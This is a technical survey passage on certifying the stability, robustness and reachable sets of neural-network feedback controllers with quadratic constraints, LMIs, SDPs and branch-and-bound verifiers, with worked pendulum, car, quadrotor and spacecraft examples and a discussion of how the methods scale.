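As with the saturating amplifier, the sector [0, 1] is useful only if the plant is stable without its controller. Analyzing a controller for an unstable plant requires tighter sectors, which hold only while the neurons' inputs stay within limits. For example, tanh lies in the sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1] as long as its input v satisfies |v| ≤ v̄.

Yin and colleagues compute the limits layer by layer, starting from a limit v̄ that the user chooses for the inputs of the first layer. With tanh neurons and no biases, the outputs of that layer cannot exceed tanh(v̄). The input of a second-layer neuron is a weighted sum of these outputs, so its limit is tanh(v̄) times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The same calculation gives the limits for later layers.

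All of this assumes that the plant's state keeps the first layer within its limit. The method therefore also requires the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie where that is true. For each first-layer neuron, this adds the LMI

[v̄², Wᵢ; Wᵢᵀ, P] is positive semidefinite,

where Wᵢ is the neuron's row of W₁. As with the polynomial constraints, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then stays there and converges to equilibrium, so the ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction. A larger v̄ leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but makes the sectors wider, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

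The result can depend strongly on how one describes the network. In the loop xₙ₊₁ = 1.5xₙ + aₙ with a = −sat(1.5x), we can first treat the controller as one neuron with input v = 1.5x and saturation as its activation function. For |v| ≤ v̄, with v̄ above 1, the ratio s = sat(v)/v lies between 1/v̄ and 1, and the loop becomes xₙ₊₁ = 1.5(1 − s)xₙ. The state shrinks as long as s is above 1/3, so any v̄ below 3 works, which certifies every starting state with |x| < 2. This bound is exact because x = 2 is another equilibrium.

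The same controller can be written with two ReLU neurons, whose inputs are 1.5x + 1 and 1.5x − 1. At equilibrium, the first neuron is on and the second is off. Measured from there, their sectors are [1/v̄, 1] and [0, 1 − 1/v̄]. The controller's gain is the difference between the two neurons' gains, so the sectors allow it to fall as low as 2/v̄ − 1. This exceeds 1/3 only if v̄ < 1.5, so the test certifies only |x| < 1, half the true range. The separate sectors allow both neurons to leave their linear range at the same time, but in the actual controller the first does so only for x below −2/3 and the second only for x above 2/3.

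### A pendulum, a car and an uncertain actuator

Yin and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Its motor delivers at most 0.7 newton meters, slightly less than the torque from gravity when the pendulum is horizontal. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases. It was trained with policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, on a model with a time step of 0.02 seconds.

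This loop contains two more nonlinearities, the motor's saturation and the sine of the angle θ in the gravity term, and each gets its own constraints. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the difference θ − sin θ lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and has slopes between 0 and 0.255. The first-layer limit is v̄ = 0.1, which puts tanh in the sector [0.9967, 1]. With these constraints, the solver finds an ellipse of angles and angular velocities that lies within both limits, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the upright position.

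In this ellipse, the first layer therefore differs from a linear map by at most 0.33%. Such a certificate establishes little about how the network behaves when the pendulum is far from upright, where a nonlinear controller could be most useful.

The test can also include unmodeled dynamics. Suppose the actuator delivers a + q instead of the command a, where q = Δ(a) is an unknown response with gain at most g. The signal q joins x and u as a free variable, and the inequality gets the term μ(g²a² − q²), where the solver chooses the weight μ ≥ 0. If the constraint has memory, the state of its filter joins x in the Lyapunov function, and the test certifies the starting states in the part of the ellipsoid where the filter's state is zero. The constraint must be hard, and the proof assumes that Δ starts at rest.

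Yin and colleagues apply this to a car with an uncertain steering actuator. The model's four states are the car's distance from the edge of the lane, its heading error, and the rates of change of both. In this example, they also describe the neurons with the one-step Zames–Falb constraint that Lessard, Recht and Packard used for optimization algorithms. The constraint accounts for the neurons' slope limits but adds one filter state per neuron. With a two-state plant and 64 neurons, P would grow from 3 distinct entries to 2,211.

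### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

Restricting the region works well for tanh because tanh is almost linear near zero. It does not help with a ReLU neuron whose input is zero at equilibrium. Any interval around zero contains positive inputs, which the neuron leaves unchanged, and negative inputs, which it sets to zero, so the sector remains [0, 1].

However, ReLU has other useful properties. If u = ReLU(v), then u and u − v are both nonnegative, and at least one of them is zero. For any two neurons i and j, it follows that

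uᵢuⱼ ≥ 0, (uᵢ − vᵢ)(uⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, uᵢ(uⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, uᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) = 0.

The solver can sum these products with any nonnegative weights, except that the last product's weight can have either sign. The constraints for general slope-restricted functions use only products of an output with a difference uⱼ − vⱼ, and they limit the row and column sums of the weights. The ReLU constraints have no such limit, so they include the constraints for slope-restricted functions as a special case.

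The inequalities also hold if i and j stand for the same neuron at two different times, which yields constraints with memory. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derived these for a single neuron and found larger stability margins than with Zames–Falb multipliers, in some cases dramatically larger. In March 2026 the same group extended them to several neurons. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, test the extension on a recurrent network with two neurons:

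v₁ = −0.13/(z − 0.98)·u₁ + 0.21/(z − 0.92)·u₂ + d₁

v₂ = −0.3/(z − 0.97)·u₁ − 0.1/(z − 0.91)·u₂ + d₂.

The term 0.21/(z − 0.92) means that an output of neuron 2 affects neuron 1 from the next step on, with a factor that starts at 0.21 and shrinks by 8% at each further step. The table gives upper bounds on the gain from the disturbances d₁ and d₂ to the output u₁.

| Constraints | No memory | 1 past step | 2 past steps | 3 past steps |
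|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 1 | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

Without memory, the ReLU constraints reduce the bound from 14.22 to 4.017. Adding a single past step to the slope constraints reduces it more, to 1.787. The ReLU constraints and memory together give 1.136. The solver takes 1.3 seconds on average with three past steps, compared with 0.46 seconds without memory. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that adding past steps never worsens the optimal bound.

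Testing one disturbance gives a lower bound on the true gain. Let d₂ be 0.21 at one step, let d₁ be 1 at the next, and let both be zero otherwise. The output at the second step is 1 + 0.21² = 1.044, and the size of the disturbance is √(1 + 0.21²) = 1.022. The true gain is at least the ratio of these, 1.022, so the bound of 1.136 is at most about 11% too high. The bound of 1.698 may be less conservative than this comparison suggests, because it covers all functions with slopes between 0 and 1, and some of them may produce a larger gain than ReLU. These figures all come from one small example that the researchers call academic.

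### Certifying a controller after training

For a fixed controller, the test is an LMI. If the controller's weights are also unknown, they multiply P and the λᵢ, and the problem is no longer convex. Restricting the problem further can avoid this. For example, *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) derives LMIs for controller design from local constraints on the difference between two inputs of the activation function, but these LMIs are more conservative.

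Calafiore and El Ghaoui instead separate training from certification. Their controllers are implicit networks, in which any neuron can feed any other:

v = Wu + Uy + b, u = φ(v),

where y is the measurement. A layered network is the special case in which W has nonzero entries only from earlier layers to later ones. In general, the equations for u contain a loop, and there may be no solution or several. Calafiore and El Ghaoui show that exactly one solution exists if the matrix of absolute values |W| has a largest eigenvalue below 1 and φ has slopes between −1 and 1. A change in u then returns smaller after each pass around the loop, in a suitable measure of size, and repeated substitution converges. It is enough for the absolute values in each row of W to add up to less than 1, and a training program can enforce this by correcting W after every update.

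After training, the program fixes the weights and checks whether the LMI has a solution. If it does, the controller passes, and the proof holds regardless of how training arrived at the weights. Otherwise, training resumes with a penalty on the amount by which the controller violates the LMI, or with a different architecture. This process may never produce a controller that passes.

The worked example uses the plant xₙ₊₁ = 1.2xₙ + aₙ, with no limit on the command aₙ. The controller has two neurons with hand-chosen weights, and each neuron feeds both itself and the other. The activation function is a leaky ReLU, which halves negative inputs instead of blocking them. The LMI gives a bound of 1.3006x₀² on the total cost, in which each step contributes xₙ² + 0.05aₙ² and is weighted 2% less than the one before. The network is small enough that the equations can be solved exactly, which gives a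 = −1.2174x for both positive and negative x. The true cost is 1.0744x₀², so the certified bound is 21% too high.

These certificates hold for all starting states. No such certificate can exist for an unstable plant with a limited command, because the state diverges if it starts too far from equilibrium. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore require a separate check over a limited region for such plants.

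### Training against counterexamples

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with its storage function. They use quadratic constraints only for unknown components. For everything else, they use α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs by passing bounds through each operation in turn. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether an inequality holds, the program splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

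Training starts with a controller and a quadratic storage function from an LMI method. In each round, the program samples states and disturbances at random and follows the gradient toward points where the dissipation inequality fails. It then adjusts the controller and the storage function to remove these violations and enlarge the region. The storage function is a quadratic form multiplied by a factor that a second neural network computes. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest region that it can verify.

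The test plant is again an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, now with less friction and a torque limit of 0.75 newton meters. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton meters acts on the motor, and the gain from this disturbance to the pendulum's state must not exceed 100. The second experiment has no disturbance, but an unknown component adds or removes up to 25% of the motor's torque. The areas below are in rad²/s (angle times angular velocity).

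| Method | Area, gain bound | Minutes | Area, uncertain motor | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The first two rows use the same controller and storage function, so the difference between them shows how much certified area is lost by replacing known nonlinearities with quadratic constraints. In the first experiment, the LMI certifies only a fiftieth of the area that α,β-CROWN does, but it takes two seconds instead of nine minutes. In the second, it certifies about an eighth of the area. The LMI used only constraints that hold at each instant, and constraints with memory might narrow the gap. Training increases the certified area by about 50% in the first experiment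 and 35% in the second, much less than changing the verification method does.

α,β-CROWN cannot replace constraints altogether, since it needs a formula for every component. Junnarkar and colleagues write the unknown part of the torque as 0.25·r·τ, where τ is the motor's torque and r is any number between −1 and 1, and let the program treat r as another input. This works because the constraint applies at each instant. They leave constraints with memory, such as most of those for unmodeled dynamics and delays, to future work.

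Two details weaken the certificates slightly. The program can verify only strict inequalities, so the researchers exclude a small ball around the equilibrium, where the inequality becomes an equality. They also find the box around each candidate region by sampling points and adding a margin, so any part of the region outside the box would go unchecked.

### Reachable sets over a finite time

Some requirements concern only the next few seconds, for example that a drone reach a certain area without hitting a wall. A proof then needs a set that contains every state the loop can reach at a given time. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so one looks for a larger set that still avoids the wall.

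A storage function that depends on time can provide one. Suppose that V(t, x) satisfies

V̇ + yᵀMy ≤ |d|²,

where y is the output of the filter of a hard IQC, and d is a disturbance whose total energy is at most R². If V is at most c for every starting state, integrating from 0 to T gives V(T, x(T)) ≤ c + R². The states that satisfy this inequality include all those the loop can reach at time T. Yin, Packard and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, used this idea for plants with polynomial equations and were the first to bring IQCs into reachability analysis. Their method accepts soft IQCs too, and they applied it to a model of the F-18 fighter aircraft with seven states.

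For neural network controllers, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, compute one time step after another. Quadratic inequalities describe the set of current states (σ₁ ≥ 0), the network (σ₂ ≥ 0) and a candidate set for the next state (σ₃ ≤ 0). If

σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ ≤ 0

for all values of the state and the neuron outputs, then by the S-procedure the candidate set contains every possible next state. The free coefficients enter this condition linearly, so an SDP can look for the smallest candidate. The set it finds is the starting set for the next step. If the set is an ellipsoid, one SDP per step is enough. For a polytope, the user fixes the directions of the faces, and a separate SDP pushes each face in as far as possible.

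The networks consist of ReLU neurons. For each neuron with input v and output u, the constraints are the exact relations u ≥ 0, u ≥ v and u² = uv, and slope limits apply to pairs of neurons. The same constraints cover limiting the command to its allowed range, because this works like two additional ReLU layers.

Hu and colleagues trained both of their example networks to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each command by solving an optimization problem. The first network has 15 neurons and controls a mass that moves along a line. It must bring the mass from a position between 2.5 and 3 to within 0.25 of the origin in six steps, without the speed ever exceeding 1. The computed polytopes have eight faces each, which requires 48 SDPs over the six steps. They prove that the network meets the requirement from every starting state in the given range.

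The second network has 64 neurons and controls a quadrotor with six states. Hu and colleagues made the quadrotor model linear by treating the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as the commands. They used ten ellipsoids, one every 0.1 seconds, to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target area after one second and stays within its limits on the way.

Every step starts from a set that is already too large, so the excess can accumulate. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) solves linear programs, which are easier than SDPs, and uses some of the time saved to divide the starting set into smaller pieces. Its sets are 10 times tighter than those of an earlier SDP-based method and take half the time to compute. Small pieces help because many ReLU neurons then stay either on or off throughout a piece, which makes them exactly linear there.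 α,β-CROWN also gains accuracy by splitting the problem. However, splitting can produce a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of states.

Reachable sets bound the trajectories only up to the last computed step. If the last set lies inside an ellipsoid that the stability test has certified, the two results together prove that every trajectory from the starting set converges.

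### What simulation adds to a proof

A certified region contains only safe starting states, but it may leave out many other safe ones. A single simulated trajectory that fails to converge proves that its starting state lies outside the region of attraction. Yin and colleagues therefore plot the pendulum's trajectories together with the certified ellipse, including some that start outside the region of attraction.

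A targeted search for violations can measure the remaining gap more precisely. Junnarkar and colleagues trained a pendulum controller together with its storage function. Their gradient search found no violation in regions of up to 13.1 rad²/s, and α,β-CROWN certified regions of up to 12.5 rad²/s. With this storage function, a better verification program could hardly add more than 5%, unless it also proved the inequality at points where the search found no violation but the inequality came close to failing. A different storage function might allow a larger certified region.

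Sometimes simulation is the only evidence available. In another example, Calafiore and El Ghaoui consider an unstable plant with two states and a limited command. Their saturating controller had an average cost of 1.358 over 200,000 random starting states, with a sampling error of about 0.007, while the best linear controller they found in a dense search had a cost of 3.347. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, but the result does not show that every starting state is safe, and they present it as simulation evidence, not as a certificate.

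Simulation can also check the equations behind a certificate. Junnarkar and colleagues certify a discrete-time pendulum model built with Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each 0.01-second step. The proof applies to this model, not to the differential equations it approximates. Simulating the differential equations with a much smaller step would show whether the approximation matters for the trajectories tried, but any errors in the pendulum's mass, friction or motor model would still affect both the simulation and the proof.

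## Measured cost and tightness on large neural networks

The neural network controllers certified so far have at most 64 neurons. Networks in everyday use can be thousands of times larger, and solving a semidefinite program (SDP) for one can exhaust a computer's memory before it produces a bound. Tests that need less computation run on much larger networks, but they don't use everything we know about the loop, so they certify less.

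### Where the cost comes from

Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the solution in a series of Newton steps. Each step solves a system of linear equations with one equation for each scalar unknown in the SDP. Solving K such equations takes about K³/3 operations.

For a plant with n states, P has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, so the work per step grows like n⁶. With 240 states, P has 28,920 unknowns. The linear equations have 836 million coefficients, which fill 6.7 GB of memory, and solving them takes about 8 trillion operations per step. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013) puts the worst-case work for solving a whole dense SDP at n^6.5, multiplied by a factor for the desired accuracy, but says the work is much smaller in practice.

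Each neuron adds one row to the linear matrix inequality (LMI) and one unknown weight. If the solver doesn't exploit the zeros in the matrix, the number of operations needed to set up the Newton equations grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons. Going from 500 neurons to 4,000 multiplies that work by 4,096.

Constraints with memory also enlarge P. The filter that Vahedi Noori and colleagues use for ReLU networks stores the input and output of every neuron at each past step. For a plant with four states and a network with 514 neurons, storing one past step would increase the number of unknowns in P from 10 to 533,028. On their two-neuron example, they also tried a faster method that treats four consecutive steps as one long step and uses constraints without memory. It took 0.8 seconds, less time than the constraints with three steps of memory, but gave a gain bound of 2.357 instead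 of 1.136.

### Eliminating P for large plants

*A structure exploiting SDP solver for robust controller synthesis* (Gramlich, Holicki and colleagues, 2023) avoids the n⁶ growth by removing P from the search. For fixed multiplier weights, a Riccati equation gives the largest possible P directly, so the solver searches only over the weights. The difference between this P and the equation's smallest solution becomes singular as the weights approach the limit of what the LMI allows, and the solver uses this difference to stay within the limit. Each step takes on the order of n³ operations. Earlier solvers of this kind could not require P to be positive definite, which is necessary for controller design.

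The method was tested on design problems in which every actuator's strength is uncertain by 25%, and compared with the commercial solver Mosek. The first four rows are for models of a cable with masses attached, and the last is for a model of heat flow.

| States | Unknowns in P | Mosek, seconds | Gramlich and colleagues, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,830 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 7,260 | 234 | 2.6 |
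| 240 | 28,920 | 2,095 | 19.9 |
| 960 | 461,280 | no result | 404 |
| 4,489 | 10,077,805 | no result | 8,579 |

When the number of states doubled, Mosek's time grew 22-fold and then 9-fold, well below the 64-fold growth that n⁶ implies.

All these problems have only one or two multiplier weights. With p weights, each step of the new method solves more than p(p + 3) linear matrix equations, which is 4 for one weight but 265,738 for 514 weights. The method therefore makes large plants practical to analyze but does not help with a network that has one weight per neuron.

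### Splitting the matrix of a deep network

In a layered network, each neuron exchanges signals only with the layers next to its own, so most entries of the LMI are zero. Chordal decomposition uses these zeros to replace one large matrix condition with several small ones. Take three layers with one neuron each, and suppose the matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2) has to be positive semidefinite. We can split the middle entry into t and 2 − t and require

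[2, 1; 1, t] and [2 − t, 1; 1, 2] to be positive semidefinite.

Any t between ½ and 3/2 works. If the original matrix were not positive semidefinite, no t would work, so the split loses nothing.

Whether such a split exists depends on a graph with one point for each row of the matrix, where two points are connected if the corresponding entry may be nonzero. The graph must be chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more points has a connection between two points that are not neighbors on the cycle. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) treats a layered network as a chain, which is chordal, and gives an image classifier with two layers of 64 neurons as an example.

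In a feedback loop, the plant connects the network's output to its input, which turns the chain into a ring, and a long ring is not chordal. A requirement that relates a network's output to its input has the same effect. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, solve this by including the last layer in every small matrix, and they prove that the result is equivalent to the original SDP. A second split makes the matrices even smaller. They did not prove that the second split is lossless, but it did not reduce accuracy in their experiments.

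Their test network simulates a cart balancing a pole, and they chained copies of it to predict several time steps. For three steps (12 layers of 40 neurons), the matrix in the original SDP has only 485 rows, yet solving it sometimes ran out of memory on a server with 692 GB. To the researchers' surprise, rewriting the problem as its dual first often made solving it more than ten times faster. A likely reason is that the solver had created one equation for each of the matrix's 117,855 distinct entries. The coefficients of that many equations can fill 111 GB, whereas the dual needs only one equation for each multiplier weight.

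With this change, the undecomposed SDP was faster than the first split in nearly all the larger experiments. The second split was still the fastest on deep networks. The tests went up to 30 steps, or 4,800 neurons. Wide layers remain a problem because each small matrix must contain two whole layers. Constraints between neurons in distant layers could tighten the bounds, but they would fill in the zeros that the method depends on.

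### Bounding a network one layer at a time

Machine learning researchers call the incremental gain of a network its Lipschitz constant. The SDP LipSDP bounds this constant using the slope limits of all the neurons at once, and its matrix again grows with every layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several faster methods that work layer by layer.

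Let δv be the difference between two inputs of the network and δh the resulting difference after some layer. Suppose we already know a positive definite matrix X with |δv|² ≥ δhᵀXδh. At the input, X is the identity. The next layer computes h⁺ = φ(Wh + b). Since φ has slopes between 0 and 1,

2(δh⁺)ᵀΛ(Wδh − δh⁺) ≥ 0

for every diagonal matrix Λ with nonnegative entries. Subtracting this expression from δhᵀXδh and minimizing over δh gives a bound of the same form for the next layer, with

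X⁺ = 2Λ − ΛWX⁻¹WᵀΛ.

The Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√x, where x is the smallest eigenvalue of X after the last layer. Only one X has to be in memory at a time, so memory use does not grow with depth.

The methods differ in how they choose Λ. ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that gives all neurons in a layer the same weight. For example, suppose a network has two ReLU layers without biases, where the first multiplies its two inputs by 2 and ½ and the second multiplies them by ½ and 2. The network leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the two layers' gains gives a bound of 2 × 2 = 4, and ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.87. ECLipsE finds the exact value of 1 because it can weight the two neurons differently.

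A third method, EP-LipSDP, reaches the same optimum as LipSDP on every network. It rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues and solves it with gradient-type steps. These steps take much less memory than an interior-point method but more than the layer-by-layer formulas.

### A test between the full SDP and small gain

Once we have a Lipschitz bound, we can treat the whole network as a single component with that incremental gain. The resulting small-gain test is tiny, but it ignores the direction in which the network responds. Take the loop

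xₙ₊₁ = −0.5xₙ + φ(xₙ),

where φ has slopes between 0 and 1. The difference between two solutions is multiplied at each step by a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so all solutions converge to each other. The small-gain test knows only that φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It must also allow for a slope of −1, which would multiply the difference by −1.5, so the test fails.

Wang and colleagues keep more of this information. They study loops that contain a linear plant, a feedforward network and an uncertain component described by hard IQCs on the difference between two of its responses. They analyze pairs of trajectories because biases in the network can shift the loop's equilibrium or leave it without one.

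Let ξ collect all the signals that can influence the network's input, including the plant's state, and let w be the network's output. Wang and colleagues introduce a quadratic expression with unknown matrices,

s = δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw,

and split the full LMI into two conditions. The first contains the plant and the uncertain component:

change in storage + IQC terms + |δe|² − γ²|δd|² < s,

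where d is the disturbance, e is the output of interest and γ is the gain bound. The second condition requires the slope constraints of all the neurons, plus s, to be negative. It implies that s is never positive for any two responses of the network, so −s ≥ 0 is a quadratic constraint on the network as a whole. Adding the two conditions gives back the full LMI, and whenever the full LMI has a solution, suitable matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ exist.

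The small-gain test is the special case with Y₁ = −I, Y₃ = 0 and Y₂ = I/L², where L is the Lipschitz bound. In the example above, Y₃ encodes the fact that φ(x) increases with x.

The split loses nothing up to this point, but the second condition is still as large as the network. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues fix Y₁ and use one of the Lipschitz methods to choose the weights for every layer except the last. The recursion for X, started from −Y₁, then removes those layers from the condition. The remaining condition has one row for each entry of ξ and each neuron in the last two layers, however deep the network is.

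Fixing these weights in advance can make the test fail unnecessarily. The algorithm therefore alternates, first optimizing Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's weights, then optimizing Y₁ with the others held fixed. After at most ten rounds, it returns either a certificate or an unknown result.

A certificate means that any two trajectories with the same disturbance converge to each other, but not necessarily to a fixed point. Wang and colleagues give the example xₙ₊₁ = (0.5 + β)xₙ + b, where β is 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd ones. With b = 1, every solution ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If one trajectory of a certified loop converges to a point, all of them converge to that point.

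### Results on deep networks and a docking spacecraft

Wang and colleagues first tested synthetic networks with 50 neurons per layer, in loops with a one-state plant and a five-state plant. They ran all the tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the certified bounds on the incremental gain. The layer weights came from EP-LipSDP for the bounds labeled "optimal" and from ECLipsE-GC, an improved version of ECLipsE-Fast, for those labeled "formula".

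| Test | 1 state, 20 layers | 1 state, 100 layers | 1 state, 5,000 layers | 5 states, 20 layers | 5 states, 100 layers | 5 states, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory | 7.76 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced, optimal | 6.51 | 6.49 | out of memory | 7.91 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Reduced, formula | 7.75 | 7.88 | 6.92 | 8.85 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
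| Small gain, optimal | 7.40 | 7.35 | out of memory | 9.82 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small gain, formula | 9.28 | 9.47 | 7.61 | 10.74 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

The full SDP worked up to 60 layers and ran out of memory at 80. Xue and colleagues' chordal version gave identical bounds and failed at the same depth. At 20 layers, the reduced test with optimal weights was within 2% of the full SDP, while the small-gain bounds were 14% and 27% too high. At 5,000 layers, only the formulas worked, since ECLipsE needed more than an hour.

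For networks with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers, one run of the reduced test took about as long as one run of the small-gain test. The reported times do not include the search for the smallest certifiable gain, which takes several runs.

The largest of these networks has 250,000 neurons and about 12.5 million weights. The bounds hardly change with depth, which suggests that the added layers do little to make the loop harder to control. These experiments therefore show that the method can handle networks this large, but they are weaker evidence of how tight its bounds would be for a deep network trained on a demanding task.

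The second experiment is closer to an engineering problem: a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another one in orbit. Its position and velocity relative to the target make up the four states. A linear controller computes the thrust once per second, and a trained network with layers of 256, 256 and 2 tanh neurons adds a correction. The strength of each of the two thrusters is uncertain by 5%. The gain is from thrust disturbances to the four states.

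The full SDP certifies a gain of 1.15. The reduced test gives 1.23 with optimal weights (7% above the full SDP) and between 1.38 and 1.48 with the other methods. The small-gain test gives 1.79 at best (56% above the full SDP) and 2.10 at worst.

The reduced test is not really necessary for this network. It only shrinks the matrix from 522 rows to 266, because the last two layers contain half of the neurons. The test is worthwhile for networks with many layers of moderate width. The docking model has no limit on thrust, so these bounds do not cover maneuvers in which the thrusters saturate.

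### Comparison with branch-and-bound verification

Branch-and-bound programs such as α,β-CROWN check the actual network on many small boxes of states instead of using constraints on its neurons. Junnarkar and colleagues write that recent work of this kind has made progress on stability for exactly known plants, while disturbances and model errors have received less attention.

The certified regions for the pendulum were far larger than the LMI method's, but the networks were small. The controller has eight neurons, and the learned storage function's network has two layers of 128 neurons in one experiment and two layers of 32 in the other. With the controller unchanged, switching from a quadratic storage function to the learned one increased verification time on a high-end graphics card from 9 to 33 minutes in the first experiment and from 21 to 99 minutes in the second.

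| Test | Largest network | Guarantee | Unmodeled components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP, Wang and colleagues | 3,000 neurons | all states | hard IQCs, with or without memory |
| Chordal SDP, Xue and colleagues | 4,800 neurons | network alone, for a given set of inputs | none |
| Reduced test, Wang and colleagues | 250,000 neurons | all states | hard IQCs, with or without memory |
| α,β-CROWN, Junnarkar and colleagues | 8 neurons, plus 256 in the storage function | bounded region | constraints that hold at each instant |

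The researchers used different computers and studied different problems, so the sizes are not fundamental limits. For branch and bound, the number of states matters more than the number of neurons, and the pendulum loop has only four states. Comparing two trajectories, as Wang and colleagues do, would double the number of dimensions that branch and bound would have to split.

The guarantees also apply to different kinds of loops. Wang and colleagues use the slope range [0, 1] for all inputs, so the rest of the loop must be stable without the network. In the docking example, the linear controller stabilizes the rest of the loop. The pendulum has no second controller to do this, so it needs a proof for a limited region.

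### What blocks much larger models

Width is now a bigger obstacle than depth. If the network's output has 10,000 entries, the matrix Y₂ alone has 50 million unknowns. Controllers usually have few outputs, which keeps Y₂ small, but the reduced LMI still has a row for every neuron in the layer before the output. The recursion also inverts a matrix as wide as the layer at every step. Rounding errors can build up over thousands of layers, so a certificate for a very deep network needs a separate check that accounts for them.

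The attention layers in large language models do not satisfy the constraints at all. An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of the whole sequence. The weights depend on products of the vectors, so the layer multiplies signals by each other, whereas a neuron applies a fixed function to a single number.

A standard dot-product attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as a sequence of three numbers shows. Let x₁ = 0, x₂ = c and x₃ = −c, and let the first output be the average of the three numbers with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0 all the weights are 1/3, and the derivative of this output with respect to x₁ is (1 + 2c²)/3. The derivative is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It grows without bound as c increases, so neither LipSDP nor a global small-gain test can be applied to the layer.

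If the inputs to an attention layer stay within known limits, the layer's derivative is bounded and a local certificate is possible. Most language models provide such limits by rescaling each vector to a standard size before it enters the layer. But the rescaling divides by √(variance + ε), and near zero variance it amplifies differences by up to 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying such factors over dozens of layers would give a finite bound far too large to be useful.

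Language models also add each layer's input to its output, but Wang and colleagues' recursion assumes that a layer receives only the previous layer's output. Branch and bound works on bounded boxes, so it does not need a global slope limit, but a sequence of a thousand vectors has far too many dimensions to split. None of the networks in the table contains an attention layer.

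## Flight tests and laboratory plants: does the constraint describe the real system?

Engineers need measurements to check whether a real machine's unknown parts satisfy the assumed constraints. These measurements can show that a constraint is violated, but they can't confirm that it holds for every possible input.

### What a recording can refute

Suppose an engineer assumes that an unknown component has a gain of at most 0.5. In a test, the component starts at rest, receives the inputs 2, 1 and 0 at successive steps, and returns 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The input energy is 5, so under this assumption the output energy can be at most 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The recorded output energy is 1.36, so the assumption is false, and the gain must be at least √(1.36/5), or about 0.52.

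Three steps are enough because the gain bound is a hard constraint. With a soft constraint, later signals can make up for an early deficit, so the engineer has to keep recording until the signals die out. However, if each output reading could be off by up to 0.05 because of measurement error, the true outputs might be 0.55, 0.75 and 0.55, and the bound allows their energy of 1.17.

If the measured outputs had been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio of output size to input size would have been 0.37, which is within the bound of 0.5. But a larger input might reveal a gain above 0.5, and so might a sine wave near a resonance that the test barely excited. No finite set of recordings covers all inputs. Even if the engineer knows that the component is linear and time-invariant, the impulse response after the recording ends remains unknown.

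Linear time-invariant components are easier to check one frequency at a time. Pfifer and Seiler picture the constraint at each frequency as a disk or half-plane in which the component's response must lie. A single measured response outside that region shows that the component violates the constraint, unless measurement error could explain the difference.

Engineers usually can't measure the input and output of Δ directly. In the motor loop, for example, they have to infer the fictitious voltage u₂ from the difference between the measured and predicted motion, and that difference also contains sensor noise and outside disturbances.

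### Ranking aircraft controllers in simulation

In *Robust Control Design and Analysis for Small Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), Palframan applied IQC analysis to the Telemaster, a small unmanned airplane at Virginia Tech. Flights supplied data for the constraints, but Palframan compared the controllers only in simulation.

The uncertain components cover the mass (within 10%), the center of gravity, the moments of inertia (within 15%), errors in six aerodynamic coefficients, and unmodeled behavior of the servomotors and the propulsion system. Palframan measured the servomotors' frequency response and chose a bound that covers every measured point with some margin.

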